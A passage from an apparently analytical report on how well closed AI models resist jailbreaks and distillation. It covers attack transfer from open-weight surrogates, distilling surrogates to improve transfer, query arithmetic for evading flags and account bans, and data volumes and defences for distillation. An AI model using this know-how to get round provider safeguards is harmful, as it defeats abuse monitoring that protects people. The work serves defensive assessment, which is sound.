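The formula gives a success rate of about 31% when the attacker and the target both score 62%, roughly the level of the strongest attacker in the study. Against a target that scores 82%, the same attacker would succeed about 7% of the time. With the scores reversed, the rate rises to about 73%. These rates all assume the same budget, so an attacker with a lower rate would probably need more queries to get the same result.

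This means a closed model can become easier to jailbreak even if it doesn't change. When it is released, the best open-weight model available to attackers may be much less capable. If the lag described earlier holds, an open-weight model will catch up three to seven months later, and an attacker using it should need fewer queries than on release day.

The curve may not be reliable. AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to human attackers in a public competition and found almost no relationship. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models, and AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on the effort a company puts into its defences. Panfilov and colleagues found that four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their scores would predict, probably because of heavier safety training.

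A good method can also make up for a weak attacking model. The leading attack in the comparison by He and colleagues used a helper model with about 7 billion parameters, far less capable than GPT-4o. It still succeeded on 98.5% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, averaging fewer than four queries per request. The capability gap between attacker and target is probably more useful for predicting how one kind of attack will fare as models improve than for judging how safe a particular model is.

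Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retest their deployed models whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model. This recommendation doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve.

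## When attacks found on open models work on closed ones

The query counts in the previous section come from searches on the target itself. If an attacker searches on an open-weight surrogate instead, the number of queries they still need to make on the closed model depends on the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks that work on the surrogate that also work on the closed model. Published rates range from 2% to over 80%, so an assessor could justify almost any conclusion about a provider's limits by picking one of them.

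### From image classifiers to chatbots

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that inputs prepared on a substitute could fool classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, but the reasons took longer to work out. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews several later explanations. In 2017 Florian Tramèr and colleagues identified properties of the data that lead to transfer between simple models. Ambra Demontis and colleagues argued in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019) that transfer also depends on how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are. A model's gradient shows which small changes to an input would change the output most, so a change that misleads one model will probably mislead another with a similar gradient. Also in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that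 different models tend to learn the same fragile patterns. These patterns help the models sort the training data, but a small change to the input can disrupt them.

Text was harder to attack than images because a prompt consists of separate tokens, which can't be shifted by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Before 2023, researchers struggled to make automated searches work reliably on chatbots, even when they had the weights. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported a search that reliably found short strings of text that made a model comply with a harmful request. The researchers worked mainly on Vicuna, a family of small open-weight chatbots, then tried the strings on commercial ones. The success rate was up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

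Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why the attack worked so much better on OpenAI's models. Later experiments have made this explanation more plausible.

### What later tests found

The first follow-ups were less alarming. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested strings of this kind on 13 open models and found that a string that worked on one model did not reliably work on others.

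Success rates vary widely in more recent tests on closed models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven attacks. The researchers prepared prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and tried the successful ones on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success rates ran from 2.0% to 64.0% on o4-mini and from 2.7% to 71.3% on Gemini. For most attacks, the rates on the two closed models were within a few points of each other, so the choice of attack mattered far more than which of the two models it targeted.

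The method that Zou and colleagues had introduced three years earlier had the lowest rates in that comparison. Its rate fell from 84% to about 2%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because 84% was the best result of a search over several models and many requests at once. The drop still suggests that a transfer rate can go out of date quickly, in either direction.

Transfer can also depend heavily on the target model. *JailBound* (2026) developed prompts on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and tested them on many others. Transfer rates were lowest for Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models, while Google's Gemini models fell between these and the most susceptible open models. Rates for open models ranged from 35.5% to 56.5% across others in the Qwen2.5 series and from 24.0% to 50.2% across four Llama models. Being in the same family as the source model helped the attacks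 less than one might expect, since the smallest Qwen model was harder to attack this way than the smallest Llama.

### Why similar models share weaknesses

Angell and colleagues also studied what makes an attack transfer. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. A judging model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. An attack's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, while its success depends on the highest score.

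They also needed a measure of how alike two models are. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and prompts that the model treats as similar end up close together. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is then

similarity = (neighbour links present in both models) ÷ (neighbour links present in either)

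A score of 1 would mean that both models group the prompts identically, but scores rarely exceeded 0.5. Because the prompts were harmless, the score doesn't depend on what either model refuses.

The stronger an attack was on the first model, and the more similar the two models were, the more likely it was to work on the second. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is a little worrying for frontier models, which are much larger.

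Transfer also depended on the type of attack. The ICLR 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that prompts asking the model to play a character transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Its explanation is that ordinary language draws on representations the models share, while a cipher relies on one model's quirks.

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, though, so it can't fully explain why attacks transfer better one way than the other. When Ball and colleagues moved attacks between a small Llama model and a small Qwen model, those found on Llama, which was harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which would hide such a difference.

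Ball and colleagues also looked at how the attacks changed each model's internal state. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", roughly the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In all four models tested, attacks that moved the state further away from refusal were more likely to work on other requests. How similar the requests were in meaning made little difference.

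### Harmless answers make a better surrogate

If similarity helps attacks transfer, an attacker might try to make a surrogate more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues tested this on three pairs of open-weight models by training one model in each pair, the surrogate, on the other's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. Similarity rose in every pair, and the largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the trained surrogate, whether already known or newly developed on it, then succeeded more often on the target.

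This is distillation, though for a different purpose from a rival's, and it links commercial copying to jailbreaking, two threats that a provider might otherwise assess separately. A laboratory that distils a closed model for commercial reasons may also produce a better surrogate. If it then publishes the weights, anyone can use that surrogate without querying the provider. Measures against distillation may therefore also reduce the risk of jailbreaks, and a provider that judges them only by the sales they protect will undervalue them.

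The result also fits the guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT. But every model in these experiments had open weights, and the largest one imitated had 27 billion parameters. Training a small model on the answers of a larger one from the same family barely changed their similarity, which suggests to Angell and colleagues that a model's capacity limits how closely it can imitate another. A small surrogate might gain much less from a frontier model's answers. However, similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, so fewer than 52,000 answers might be enough.

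There is separate evidence that a model's answers to harmless prompts carry information about its safety. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 82 models made by 24 providers and mapped the models so that those with similar answers were close together. A model's position on the map helped predict how easily it could be jailbroken, and a map based on harmless prompts worked about as well as one based on a typical category of harmful prompts.

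The closest surrogate for a closed model may be the open model it was trained from. Some companies take an open-weight model, train it further and sell access to the result while keeping the new weights private. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that, for models derived from one Llama 2 chatbot, the original's internal representations alone were enough to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a held-out derived model. The predictions were right around 75% of the time or more. Such a product is closed in the sense used here, but an assessor should assume that attackers can do most of their search on the original open model.

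### Where transfer fails

The strongest contrary evidence comes from images, which many chatbots accept. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on more than 40 open-weight models, 18 of which the researchers built themselves. The images always jailbroke the model they were developed on but had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same language component or the same image component. An image developed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others. These results are surprising because misleading images do transfer between classifiers.

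The researchers then tried cases where transfer should have been easy. In one, they attacked a model with an image and tested the same image on three near-copies, which had the same starting point and some extra training data. The near-copies' answers scored between 40% and 60% for harmful help, compared with about 15% before the attack and 87.5% for the attacked model. In another, they kept training the same model after the attack. By the end of its third pass through the data, its score had dropped to about 40%, not far above the 30% expected without any attack. Transfer became strong only when they attacked eight models that were all very similar to the target, and even then the attack failed completely on one target, which was trained by a different procedure.

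So transfer depended on similarity, as it did for Angell and colleagues, but the models had to be almost identical. One possible reason is the number of images an attacker can choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a typical text attack chooses among at most about 10^100 strings, while there are about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used. With that many options, a search can easily find an image that works only on the models used in the search. They also suspect that transfer depends partly on how a model passes image information to its language component.

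They don't rule out transferable image attacks, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) has since reported images developed with open models that got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Text attacks can also fit too closely to the model they were developed on. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined why attacks developed on one Llama 2 chatbot failed on a larger one. They removed parts of the prompt one at a time and measured how much each part affected the model's reading of the user's intent. On the smaller model, the text added by the attack accounted for 63% of the total effect, and the words that revealed the harmful purpose accounted for very little. On the larger model, the added text's share fell to 35%, the revealing words' share roughly doubled, and the model refused.

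The attack also depended on the exact order of its text. When Lin and colleagues swapped the two halves of the added string, the attack's success rate fell from 63% to 40%, even on the model it was made for. They call this overfitting, because the search had exploited details of one model's parameters that other models don't share. Providers of closed models can't rely on this weakness, because it is specific to particular attacks, and the same paper presents one that transfers better.

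### What differs between the studies

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are side by side.

| Study | Kind of attack | Target models | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Optimised strings | Commercial chatbots of 2023 | From 2.1% to 84%, depending on the provider |
| Meade and colleagues | Optimised strings | 13 open models | Inconsistent |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Optimised images | Over 40 open models | Almost none, except between near-copies |
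| Lin and colleagues | Optimised strings and rewritten prompts | Mainly a larger sibling, in the analysis above | Unreliable |
| Angell and colleagues | 33 known strategies, many in plain language | 20 open-weight models | Higher for strong attacks and similar models |

The failures mostly involve attacks that a computer has fitted to one model's parameters, while the successes tend to involve prompts that a person could read. This difference may also explain an apparent contradiction about attack strength. Angell and colleagues found that stronger attacks transfer better, but in *JailBound* the prompts that a search had optimized most heavily on the surrogate transferred less well than others. Strength should carry over when an attack exploits something that many models share, but not when it comes from a long search that fitted the attack to one model.

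Studies also define success differently. Angell and colleagues count an attack as successful if the best of ten answers gives harmful help. This favors the attacker, although their judging model is strict about what counts as help. They warn that weaker judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a jailbreak, even if it contains nothing harmful, and so overstate transfer considerably.

A reported success rate also depends on which requests it counts. Suppose an attack works on half of the test requests on the surrogate, and a fifth of those successes also work on the closed model. The transfer rate is 20%, but the attack succeeded on only 10% of the whole test set. The 20% figure matters for query limits because an attacker can discard the requests that failed on the surrogate before sending anything to the provider.

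### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) show in *Surrogate Fidelity* why checking whether a surrogate gives the same answers as the target could mislead an assessor. They studied when findings in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, carry over from an open model to a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about short passages.

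First they measured how well one model's confidence in its answers predicted another's. Then, to see what each answer depended on, they deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much the models' confidence changed. They report agreement as *r*², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Between open and closed models, the median was 0.67 for confidence in the answers and 0.40 for the effect of deleting a sentence, so two models can apparently agree on an answer for rather different reasons. When they deleted single words instead, the median over all pairs of models was only 0.17.

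The researchers qualify this finding. Much of the agreement on answers comes from both models getting the question right. The two medians were 0.50 and 0.43 on questions whose correct answer was yes, and about equal on those whose correct answer was no. When the comparison covered only questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, and the models agreed more on what mattered in the passage than on confidence.

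The study didn't test jailbreaks, and it left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their APIs return no token probabilities. Agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a jailbreak will transfer, because a jailbreak depends on how a model reacts to particular wording. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, a Qwen model picked out the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that people should measure whether a surrogate is valid for their purpose. For jailbreaks, that means trying attacks on the target and counting how many work.

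Their results are compatible with the idea that models share representations, because the two studies measure different kinds of similarity. Angell and colleagues test only whether two models group the same prompts together, while Chlenski and colleagues test whether the models respond to a change in the same way, which is a much stricter standard.

### The safeguards a surrogate lacks

An open-weight model includes whatever safety training its developer gave it, but not another company's safeguard classifiers, which stay on that company's servers. Training a surrogate on harmless answers reveals very little about those classifiers, because a classifier doesn't change the answers it lets through. To learn what a classifier blocks, an attacker has to send the provider requests that the classifier might flag. This can take a lot of queries, as it did in AISI's search, which used 660,000.

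Even an imperfect classifier can greatly reduce the transfer rate. Suppose that 20% of the attacks prepared on a surrogate would work on the closed model without a classifier, and that a classifier stops 95% of those. The rate for the whole system is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since attacks that get past a model may be unusually hard for a classifier to recognise, or unusually easy, as long strings of odd text are. If an assessor measured the 20% through the provider's public service with the classifiers running, that figure already includes their effect, and applying the 95% reduction would count it twice.

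Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model because an attacker can use distillation to approximate the model, including the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. Stronger safety training therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. A provider can also audit and replace a separate classifier without retraining the model.

Defenders can also use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) builds on the observation that jailbreaks aimed at a large model often work on much smaller ones. A provider could therefore run each prompt through a small, cheap model first and check whether that model's answer is harmful. This screen would be weaker if attackers had a copy of the small model, so the provider would do better to keep its weights private.

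Defences also carry over between similar models. Helm and colleagues found that a protective instruction worked better when they chose it by matching the target to the model that behaved most like it, rather than to one from the same company. Three carefully chosen models were enough to develop protective instructions for the whole group of 82. As a first check, assessors could also use the map of models from this work to identify the most easily jailbroken quarter with high accuracy, using about 50 test prompts instead of 2,622.

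### Turning a transfer rate into a discount

With a measured transfer rate, an assessor can estimate how many queries preparation saves the attacker. If each attack prepared on the surrogate has an independent chance *t* of working on the closed model, the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *t*)^*n*, gives the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *t*)

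For small transfer rates, this is close to 3 ÷ *t*. The table rounds each result up and compares it with a hypothetical search that would take 10,000 queries if the attacker ran it entirely on the closed model.

| Transfer rate | Attempts for a 95% chance | Discount on a 10,000-query search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.95% |
| 20% | 14 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 70% |

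Even a low transfer rate eliminates most of the queries a long search would need. In this example, preparation stops saving queries only when the rate falls to about 0.03%, or one attack in 3,300. A provider therefore can't dismiss transfer just because it usually fails.

Transfer saves many queries only when a direct search would take many. The leading attack in the comparison by He and colleagues needed fewer than four queries per request against GPT-4o. Against a model that weak, preparing attacks on an open model and transferring them at a 20% success rate would increase the number of queries. Transfer matters most for the best-defended models, where a direct search would take thousands of queries and trigger many flags.

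The difference between 14 and 299 attempts can still determine whether a particular attacker succeeds. If a provider flags every attempt and closes an account after 10 flags, as in the earlier rule, 14 attempts use up at most two accounts and 299 use up about 30. At $20 per replacement account, that is $40 or $600, so a lone user with $500 can afford only the 14 attempts. To make 299 attempts, the attacker also has to produce 299 different attacks that work on the surrogate, which the assessor should record as offline work.

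Distillation can reduce the number of suspicious queries while greatly increasing the total. Suppose, again with invented figures, that training a surrogate on 52,000 harmless answers raises the transfer rate from 1% to 20%. The attacker makes 52,000 extra ordinary queries to avoid 285 suspicious ones. That is a net gain if each flag hurts the attacker more than about 180 times as much as an ordinary query does, and Debenedetti and colleagues thought the ratio could be in the thousands.

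Estimates of the transfer rate are uncertain, especially when the rate is low. If an assessor tries 100 prepared attacks on the closed model and none work, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attacks of the same kind would have a 95% chance that at least one works. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. The tests should also use more than one surrogate, since attacks may transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction, and should include plain-language attacks as well as optimised strings.

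### Why attempts are not independent

The formula treats attempts as independent, and there is good evidence against that. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 attack strings for each of four models and tested them on requests other than the ones they were made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Successes clustered heavily on certain requests and certain strings, while other combinations almost never worked. In their statistical models, the similarity between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Adding the identity of the request and the string raised this to between 61% and 79%.

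Repeated attempts can help an attacker much less when successful transfers cluster on certain requests. Suppose the average transfer rate is 20%, but half of the requests have a rate of 39% and the other half 1%. After 14 attempts, the attacker almost certainly has an answer to any request in the easy half, but has only a 13% chance of one in the hard half. The overall chance is about 57%, compared with about 95% if every request had a 20% rate. Raising the overall chance to 95% would take 230 attempts.

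Attacks prepared on the same surrogate may also fail for the same reason. If they all exploit a quirk that the closed model doesn't have, trying more of them won't help.

With this kind of clustering, the attacker needs at least as many attempts as the formula predicts, so the estimate is cautious. An attacker who learns from failures or starts with the easiest requests can still need fewer attempts than predicted. An attacker with a reusable jailbreak needs it to transfer only once.

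If the transfer rate is 20%, one in five prepared attacks works on the first attempt, regardless of how the successes cluster. Query limits and account closures can affect only the attempts that follow a failure, so a provider can prevent first-attempt successes only by lowering the transfer rate.

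## How much data distillation needs

A query limit would work against distillation if it kept a rival laboratory from collecting enough answers to train on and did not restrict honest customers. But published figures for how many answers are enough vary widely. Researchers have improved a model with 1,000 examples, while Anthropic accuses one company of taking more than 151 million exchanges.

### The volumes Anthropic has published

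Most of the large figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company said that three Chinese labs had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, and said it had high confidence in each attribution.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek collected reasoning on many kinds of task, asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and had it write censor-friendly alternatives to politically sensitive queries. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Moonshot sought coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic skills (carrying out long, multi-step tasks with software tools). MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax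 moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September, gives much higher counts.

| Laboratory | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
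| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. An earlier figure for Alibaba overlaps with them. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic, in a letter of 10 June, counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Google has published a far smaller figure, citing an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a legal and policy site.

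These counts measure traffic, and the resulting training set can be much smaller. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period, and says that most of them were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Agentic work raises the count further, because each step of a task is usually a separate exchange. If a typical task took 50 steps, 151 million exchanges would contain about 3 million tasks.

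A laboratory can also have more data than its own queries produced. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. A limit on a laboratory's own queries can't stop it from buying transcripts.

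### The US government's accusations and the replies

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The accusation is broader than Anthropic's because it covers GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude, but its figures are vaguer.

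The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement. Their evidence includes lists of the models each company used, but one list conflicts with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month, long after the original R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but mid-2025 would still be too early.

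They also say that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction.

China's Ministry of Commerce has given the fullest reply. In July, after US officials had accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the ministry said that the accusations had neither evidence nor legal backing. It also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied the practice while arguing that it is widespread in both countries. In September, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*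 (2026) reported that the ministry had again said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law. The companies appear to have said less. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts without its logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on advanced chips. The counts may still be accurate, but an assessor should record them as one party's measurements.

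### How few examples can be enough

Early experiments suggested that a company could collect many answers and gain very little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its style. On tasks that the training answers didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Adding more answers hardly helped, while starting from a larger open model helped a lot.

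By 2025 the open base models were much better. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions paired with a Gemini model's reasoning and answers. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. About seven points of that gain came from making the model reason for longer.

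To get those 1,000 examples, though, the researchers had Gemini answer about 59,000 questions and then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Without the longer reasoning, a model trained on the selected examples scored 50%, while one trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to only 53.3%. To prevent this experiment, a provider would have had to set its limit below 59,000 queries, or somewhat lower if the researchers had found a way to pick the best questions in advance.

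For its R1 release, DeepSeek trained a model of the same size and family on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, and that model scored 72.6% on the same competition. Training on 1,000 examples had added 30 points, and training on 800 times as many added another 16. The comparison is rough because the teachers (the models that supplied the answers) were different and the competition has only 30 questions, but the returns seem to diminish steeply.

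The 2023 and 2025 results are more consistent than they appear, because in both, most of the ability came from the base model. A thousand examples can probably teach a student (the model that learns from the answers) to make better use of mathematics it has already seen, but they are much less likely to supply knowledge it lacks. Competition mathematics is also a narrow skill, whereas a coding agent has to handle thousands of different tools and situations. This may be one reason the alleged campaigns were so much larger than the experiments.

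In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can significantly improve coding, agentic tasks and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges contain little on those subjects. Anthropic published no numbers with either finding, so "fewer" could mean 10 million exchanges or 10,000.

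If the second finding holds up, refusing dangerous requests won't keep dangerous abilities out of a distilled copy. Refusals may still have some effect. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because of the safeguards and switched to models with weaker ones, including one from another American company.

### Whether a limit could fall below these volumes

Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 queries a day. The table shows how long it would take to collect the different volumes.

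| Volume | Queries | Days with one account | Days with 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool behind the 1,000 selected examples | 59,000 | 59 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek's R1 examples | 800,000 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Attributed to MiniMax in February | 13 million | 13,000 | 13 |
| Attributed to Alibaba in September | 151 million | 151,000 | 151 |

A per-account limit would be fairly effective against someone with a single account, though even that person could collect the smallest set in two months. Against 1,000 accounts, it would only slow the largest campaigns, and it might not even do that. Anthropic says Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of under 860 per account. Xiaomi's traffic averaged about 13 exchanges per account a day. No provider could set a limit that low for paying customers.

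A provider also could not cap each organisation's total calls low enough to prevent the collection of small distillation datasets without blocking ordinary customers. A software company with 100 developers, each running a coding agent that makes 600 calls a day, would make 60,000 calls a day, which is more than Muennighoff and colleagues needed in total.

Price is not much of an obstacle either. At one cent per exchange, the figure used in the earlier example, 13 million exchanges cost $130,000 and 151 million cost about $1.5 million. Long agentic exchanges could easily cost ten times as much. But *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, an early 2026 essay by Wildeford and Bearman, cites Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A rival could pay for a very large campaign and still save money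 if the answers replaced even a small part of such work.

Usage limits can restrict how broad a distillation campaign is and how fast it runs. A laboratory that wants long agentic sessions across many programming languages and tools needs far more than 59,000 queries, and it wants them soon after a new model appears. But diminishing returns weaken this protection. If a provider cuts a campaign from 13 million exchanges to one million, the laboratory can drop its least useful queries first, so it may keep much more than one-thirteenth of the benefit.

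### How much of the Chinese laboratories' progress it explains

A provider's losses depend on how much the copied answers improve the rival's model, and the sides disagree most about this. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' work and say that DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. Anthropic argued in February that the laboratories' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The White House has been a little more restrained about the results. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in an April memorandum that the copies do not reach the full capabilities of the originals, though their makers can sell them at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale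 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the companies involved, but they describe the amount of capability that distillation transfers as "unclear and disputed". They write that mixing another model's answers into a training programme is a research problem in itself and doesn't always improve the resulting model. They also credit Chinese companies with advances of their own, but worry that distillation makes those companies look more capable of independent progress than they are, which could lead American policymakers to overestimate China.

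Much of the argument has been about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable but defended legitimate distillation as a vital part of open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The three agencies also said in their September advisory that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the start-up Snorkel AI, thought it almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable 5 so quickly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). China's commerce ministry made a similar argument, citing the short interval between American and Chinese releases.

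A laboratory can add another model's answers in a late and fairly short stage of training, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in under half an hour. Moonshot could therefore have used some Fable data in Kimi K3, but most of the model's ability would then have come from earlier training. Previous distillation campaigns could have contributed to that training too, so a short interval after one American release doesn't show that distillation was unimportant overall.

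Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the matter. The company says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and Zhipu is the only laboratory it describes as targeting Fable. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models.

The number of exchanges measures how much a laboratory collected, so it can't show how much distillation contributed to the laboratory's progress. A direct test would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained with the disputed answers and one without. Only the accused companies could run that test on their own models. On the published evidence, distillation probably helped several of these laboratories, especially with reasoning and coding, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the core of their progress.

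### Answers that are harder to learn from

If a provider can't limit the volume of answers, it can try to make each one less useful for training by rephrasing it, shortening it, removing the working steps or adding misleading material. Developers already do some of this. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which showed that the company's API silently added invented tool descriptions to some sessions. Summarizing protected reasoning also makes an answer less useful to a student model.

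Test results so far are discouraging. Jiang (2026) evaluated nine versions of such defences on three benchmarks and found that most barely weakened the student. Removing the working had a clearer effect, and the student then scored 31.4% in mathematics, the lowest of any version. However, many honest customers want to read the working.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more elaborate. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The defence shifts them towards tokens that would harm a student. To estimate the harm, the provider uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the student. In simplified form, each token's new weight is

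new weight = *p* × e^(*λh*)

where *p* is the original probability, *h* is the estimated harm to a student that trains on the token, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. When *λ* is zero, nothing changes.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and *λh* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's weight becomes 0.4 × 2.72, or about 1.09, and the first stays at 0.6. The model now picks the second token about 64% of the time. The method's basic weakness is that the customer gets a worse answer more often if the first token was the better one.

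In the range of strengths that Libon and colleagues examined, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. The 40% depends on a rather passive attacker, so the trade-off may be less tolerable than it sounds for a provider worried about rivals.

### What happens when the attacker tries harder

Nearly all earlier tests of these defences assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that we can't tell whether a defence works without first specifying the attacker's query budget (*Q*), the attacker's data budget (*D*) and the API's interface profile (*P*). The data budget is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile covers what the API accepts and returns, and what the provider does to each answer before returning it.

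If *Q* is larger than *D*, the attacker can repeat some prompts, but if it is smaller, the attacker has to choose which ones to send. Writing good new prompts can take a lot of work, whereas repeating an old one takes only another call. The alleged relaying of customers' requests therefore looks more valuable, because a company that runs a popular chatbot gets a constant supply of varied, realistic prompts from its users. This greatly increases its data budget with almost no extra work.

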